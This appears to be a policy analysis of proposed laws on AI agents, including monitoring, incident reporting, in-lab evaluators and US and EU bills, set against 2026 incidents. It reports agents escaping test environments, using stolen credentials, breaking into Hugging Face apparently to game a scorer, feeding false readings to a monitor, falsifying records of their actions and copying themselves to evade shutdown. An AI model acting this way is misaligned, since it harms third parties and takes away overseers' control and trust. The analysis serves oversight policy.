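Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that existing cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers, identifiable operators and attacks that unfold in sequence. They urge the EU to adopt a strategy for monitoring agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. The think tank Carnegie Europe published the paper five days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

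Csernatoni and Pawlak's main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, but only about 17,000 people controlled them, nearly ninety accounts each. A misconfigured database then exposed access tokens and private messages. Csernatoni and Pawlak think an ordinary security lapse like this has unfamiliar consequences when a few people run so many agents, because it is much harder to trace who is responsible for any of them.

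Agents' speed is another reason to monitor them as they work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a forensic analysis by Hugging Face that counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds. No person could have approved each action, but software could have halted an agent the first time it used a stolen credential.

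Monitoring on this scale intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, because software must read the same emails as the office assistant to monitor it properly. It can also produce too many false alarms. If a large company's agents take ten million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff will face 1,000 false alarms every day and may start to ignore them.

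Events in 2026 also suggest that monitoring is not enough. OpenAI's own tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the people on call let the test continue. Any monitoring rule would therefore need a duty to act on what the monitor finds. The AI Act already contains such a duty, but only for high-risk systems. Professional users must suspend a system when they have reason to think it may pose a risk. Reed and colleagues describe this duty as absolute, but it will not apply until December 2027. A similar duty for agents under test would have given OpenAI's on-call staff a clear instruction in June.

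Reed and colleagues also give a reason companies may not monitor closely unless a law requires it. Detailed records can show that a company knew about a problem and failed to fix it, while a company with few records can plausibly claim ignorance. A legal duty to monitor would remove most of the advantage of keeping few records.

Real-time monitoring might have helped RubyGems more than Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion itself. Outside researchers linked the junk packages to the agents on the German wiki only in September, by comparing the files both had targeted. A European or American centre that received alerts from RubyGems and the wiki could have made the same comparison months earlier, although it would still have had to persuade OpenAI to check its logs.

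### Reporting near misses and deception without injury

In early December 2026, the EU's definition of a serious incident and California's definition of a critical safety incident both depended largely on harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a broader working definition that covers events that caused harm and events that could have. The incident in late May, when agents reached the internet without permission, would count as a near miss under this definition even if the agents had done nothing else.

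Wei and Heim studied accident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that a reporting system can be designed for learning or for holding companies to account, but seldom does both well, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report their mistakes. Aviation deals with this partly by having several systems. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

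AI law could follow the same pattern. A developer whose agents broke into another company would have to report it or pay a penalty, while a developer whose agent escaped from a test without doing damage could report it in confidence. An engineer or an outside tester could report it too. The developers with the most to hide probably wouldn't report voluntarily, so legislators might prefer to make near-miss reports compulsory but bar regulators from basing fines on them.

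A small office could manage the number of incidents known so far, though critics of a broad definition usually object that it would bring in too many reports. According to The Decoder, METR, whose staff later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a report published in May 2026. They included escapes from test environments, fabricated results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done. Wei and Heim's wording could still produce too many reports, since almost any error by an agent could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances, and they acknowledge that their definition is not ready for use in a law. A statute could instead list specific events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, using credentials that nobody gave it, or falsifying records of its own actions.

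That last item would deal with deception more simply than SB 53, which also requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Without that requirement, a developer would have to report the agent that fed false temperature readings to a monitoring program and the false entries that investigators found in the records of some Hugging Face agents. Developers could fairly object that they find small deceptions all the time in tests designed to provoke deception, so the existing exception for such tests would have to stay.

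According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log every case in which an agent acts against its users' intentions and investigate the causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the most serious inquiries. The researchers would examine whether the agent deceived anyone, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. For this they would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In a more thorough inquiry, the developer would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

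METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first report so that the public learns the basic facts sooner. Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access, because weights and training data are among their most valuable secrets. Holding the inquiry on the company's premises would reduce the risk of leaks. METR also has an interest in whether its proposal is adopted, since it would be an obvious choice to carry out such investigations.

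The access METR wants would have let investigators of the Hugging Face break-in test the two explanations for the attack. They could have run the same task again after telling the agents exactly how the scorer worked. If the agents had then no longer attacked Hugging Face, that would have been strong evidence that they had originally done so to fool the scorer and not just to find answers. In the RubyGems case, a compulsory log would have helped settle whether OpenAI missed its agents' attack or knew about it and said nothing.

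### Evaluators inside laboratories and the power to stop training

Product rules that apply only once a product is sold can do little about a model that stays in the laboratory. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

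The plan would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers already use AI for much of their research, so a model with an undetected tendency to pursue its own objectives could influence its successor before evaluators had time to examine it properly. The wait would be a heavy burden, since a company that made such an advance once a year would lose the use of its best research tool for between a sixth and a quarter of the year.

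In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had earlier compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI developers. A fixed waiting period suits such slow institutions better than a rule that requires them to react to each new model.

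Hungary has proposed something similar for the EU. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that the country published an informal discussion paper in October, and that its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted it at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. The discussion paper suggests a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would take part in development and testing. They would assess risks and could slow or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous. Tanács noted that Amodei had just made similar suggestions, but thinks companies' voluntary commitments alone are not enough.

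Anthropic's conduct supports the minister's point. Martino Lena notes that the company did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and days later committed to having outside evaluators in its laboratories. Both decisions may have been defensible, but Anthropic was free to decide either way, and it could reverse its commitment just as freely.

This proposal might have done more than any other to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and testing resumed two days later. An evaluator with authority to stop the test could have kept it shut down until someone found out how the agents were getting out. This assumes that the evaluator would have learned of the problem and taken it more seriously than OpenAI's staff did, which is plausible for someone with no deadline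 to meet. The power to block training would not have helped, since OpenAI had already trained both models. The benefit is more doubtful in the RubyGems case, because OpenAI itself may not have noticed what its agents were doing.

The Hungarian plan faces practical problems that Amodei's avoids. Most of the leading laboratories are American, so the EU would have to make market access conditional on letting its experts in, or rely on the companies' consent. It would probably also have to amend the exemption for research and testing, because the Commission has no clear power over models that a company is only testing. Staffing would be difficult too, since teams of four at ten companies would require about as many people as the AI Office has in its safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European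 Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in that unit.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Amodei's critics have reason to be suspicious, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay for risk assessments and accommodate evaluators, while a new competitor may struggle to. If the government relies on the leading companies' expertise to decide which training is risky, those companies could also influence which of their rivals are allowed to train a model.

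The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A wait after each much stronger model would mostly restrict the leading developers, including Anthropic. Risk assessments and outside tests are more likely to favour large companies, though a law could exempt smaller developers or pay for their tests. The power to block training deserves the most caution, because a mistaken or biased decision could put a competitor out of business. Allowing appeals to a court and banning evaluators with a financial stake in any developer would reduce that danger.

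### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have written the proposed law that describes independent objectives most explicitly. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced on 29 September 2025, lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario". In one, an AI system "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators". In others, a system changes its safety constraints without permission, operates beyond its intended scope, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding true capabilities and objectives.

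All three kinds of independent objective fall within these definitions, even if no one is hurt. The hotel agent operated beyond the scope its operator intended, the agent that switched off the heating complaint form pursued a different goal from the landlord's, and the agent that copied itself to an outside account subverted a shutdown. But the first item on the list covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot that replies in French after a user asks for English.

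The breadth of the bill's definitions matters less than it might, because they only determine what the government tests for. The bill does not forbid a loss of control or require anyone to report one. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to measure how likely such incidents are in systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. They could not release a system until they had complied, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. Systems would not have to pass the tests, so a developer that complied could release one even if its results were alarming.

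The bill also copies the words "human-defined objectives" from the existing federal definition of AI. Its sponsors should remove that phrase, since they want to test for systems that adopt other goals.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that the demands for information, backed by penalties, make the programme "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also points out that the bill provides no new funding. Both criticisms are fair. The Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing, within 360 days, and the programme would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. Supporters can reply that the bill leaves those decisions to Congress, and that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

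The bill could also burden small developers, even though a start-up is unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations, the computing threshold, from scratch. The bill also covers anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a model for commercial use, and it sets no minimum revenue. A ten-person company that adapted a large open-weight model for hospitals could therefore have to join the programme and be subject to the same minimum fine as OpenAI.

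If the bill had been law in early 2026, government testers might have found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to leave its test environment to get a better score. They might not have seen the research prototype, because OpenAI could have argued that it was not for commercial use. The bill would not have required OpenAI to isolate its tests better or to report either break-in. Policy Soup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee.

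### The FRONTIER Act

A House bill would do more about incidents like those of 2026. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a text dated 22 July under Representative Jay Obernolte's name, uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt.

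| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Defined in seven ways | Named but not defined |
| Duty to report it | None | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that it has happened |
| Role of outsiders | Department of Energy tests each system | Yearly audits; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier |
| Power to intervene | No release without taking part in the testing | Emergency orders against development, release or internal use |
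| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation of the reporting or verification duties, with each day a separate violation |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not passed | Not passed |

The reporting duty could have made a difference in July 2026. If the takeover that OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The official in charge of AI security at the Commerce Department could then have ordered a special assessment of OpenAI's systems, although the assessment would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in. A report on the agents that reached the internet in late May would have given the department about six weeks to act before the break-in. It might also have led officials to ask about the packages that had appeared on RubyGems in May.

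All this depends on what counts as loss of control, which the bill does not define. OpenAI could have argued on 5 July that it was still in control, since its staff had found the problem and repaired the service. That argument would fail under the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, because the agents were plainly operating beyond their intended scope. Congress could combine the two bills by adopting the parts of that definition about goals, safety constraints and oversight, but not the part that covers every chatbot that fails to follow an instruction.

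Developers would also have to send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verifier licensed by the government. The yearly audit covers only whether a company keeps its promises, but the verifier would also judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so executives could not hold back an unwelcome finding.

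The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is rather loose. They are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could approve a model with a known tendency to evade control if it was also expected to bring great advances in medicine. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless wilful misconduct leads to death or serious injury. Few firms would take the job without some protection, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, verifiers' main reason to be careful is the threat of losing their licence.

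Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This is close to the power that Amodei wants, but the Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined by the same harm threshold as California uses. Officials could hardly have made that finding about the agents in OpenAI's test before the agents attacked anyone, so the test would have continued unless OpenAI chose to stop it.

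This proposal is easier on smaller developers than the Senate bill. Every developer of a frontier model would have to report incidents, but only those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This protects start-ups from regulators gradually extending the duties to them, but it could become a weakness if developers learn to build dangerous models with much less computation.

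### New EU liability rules

Members of the European Parliament have renewed their calls for AI liability legislation since the Commission withdrew its earlier proposal. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei about the case for a new European approach, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies supply parts of one AI system.

To help a victim like Hugging Face, a new law would have to let companies claim as well as individuals, and cover damage done by a model during testing. It would also have to help claimants prove their case when the system is not high-risk, which the withdrawn proposal did only to a limited extent. Under such a law, if a European court had jurisdiction, Hugging Face could have relied on OpenAI's poor containment without explaining why the agents targeted it. RubyGems would have gained little at first, because courts can order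 a defendant to hand over evidence, but for four months nobody outside OpenAI knew whom to sue.

An advantage of liability is that regulators don't need to predict what an agent will do. A developer that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to prevent them by whatever method works best. However, a business that only uses an agent has fewer records and less expertise than the developer, so it may be less able to rebut a presumption of fault. A badly drafted law could place most of the cost on small companies like the travel agency. It could also make developers more reluctant to publish what they learn from accidents, a conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim describe.

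The greatest obstacle is political. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law of this kind, and it shows little sign of wanting to. Jahangir reports that Virkkunen repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

### Enforcing the present law first

Virkkunen's position is stronger than it may look after a year of break-ins. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so nobody yet knows how well they work. The Act already lets the Commission demand documents, appoint outside experts and examine a model's source code. For models on the market, these powers provide much of the outside testing that Amodei wants. Reopening the Act could also weaken it. The last amendment, in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties by more than a year.

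A new duty would not help much if the AI Office lacked the staff or the will to enforce it. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, is dissatisfied with how the Commission enforces the Act and thinks companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models.

The argument for relying on better enforcement is weaker for models that companies only test or use themselves. According to Jahangir, the EU's scientific advisers are calling for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use, but better enforcement cannot provide that oversight where the AI Act does not apply. The argument is weaker still in the United States, which has no federal statute on loss of control to enforce.

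The EU would also struggle to do everything at once, because the AI Office's 40 or so safety specialists would have to examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers, write guidance for agents and perhaps staff Hungary's teams. Unless governments pay for more specialists, each one sent to a laboratory would leave one fewer to investigate the incidents that have already happened.
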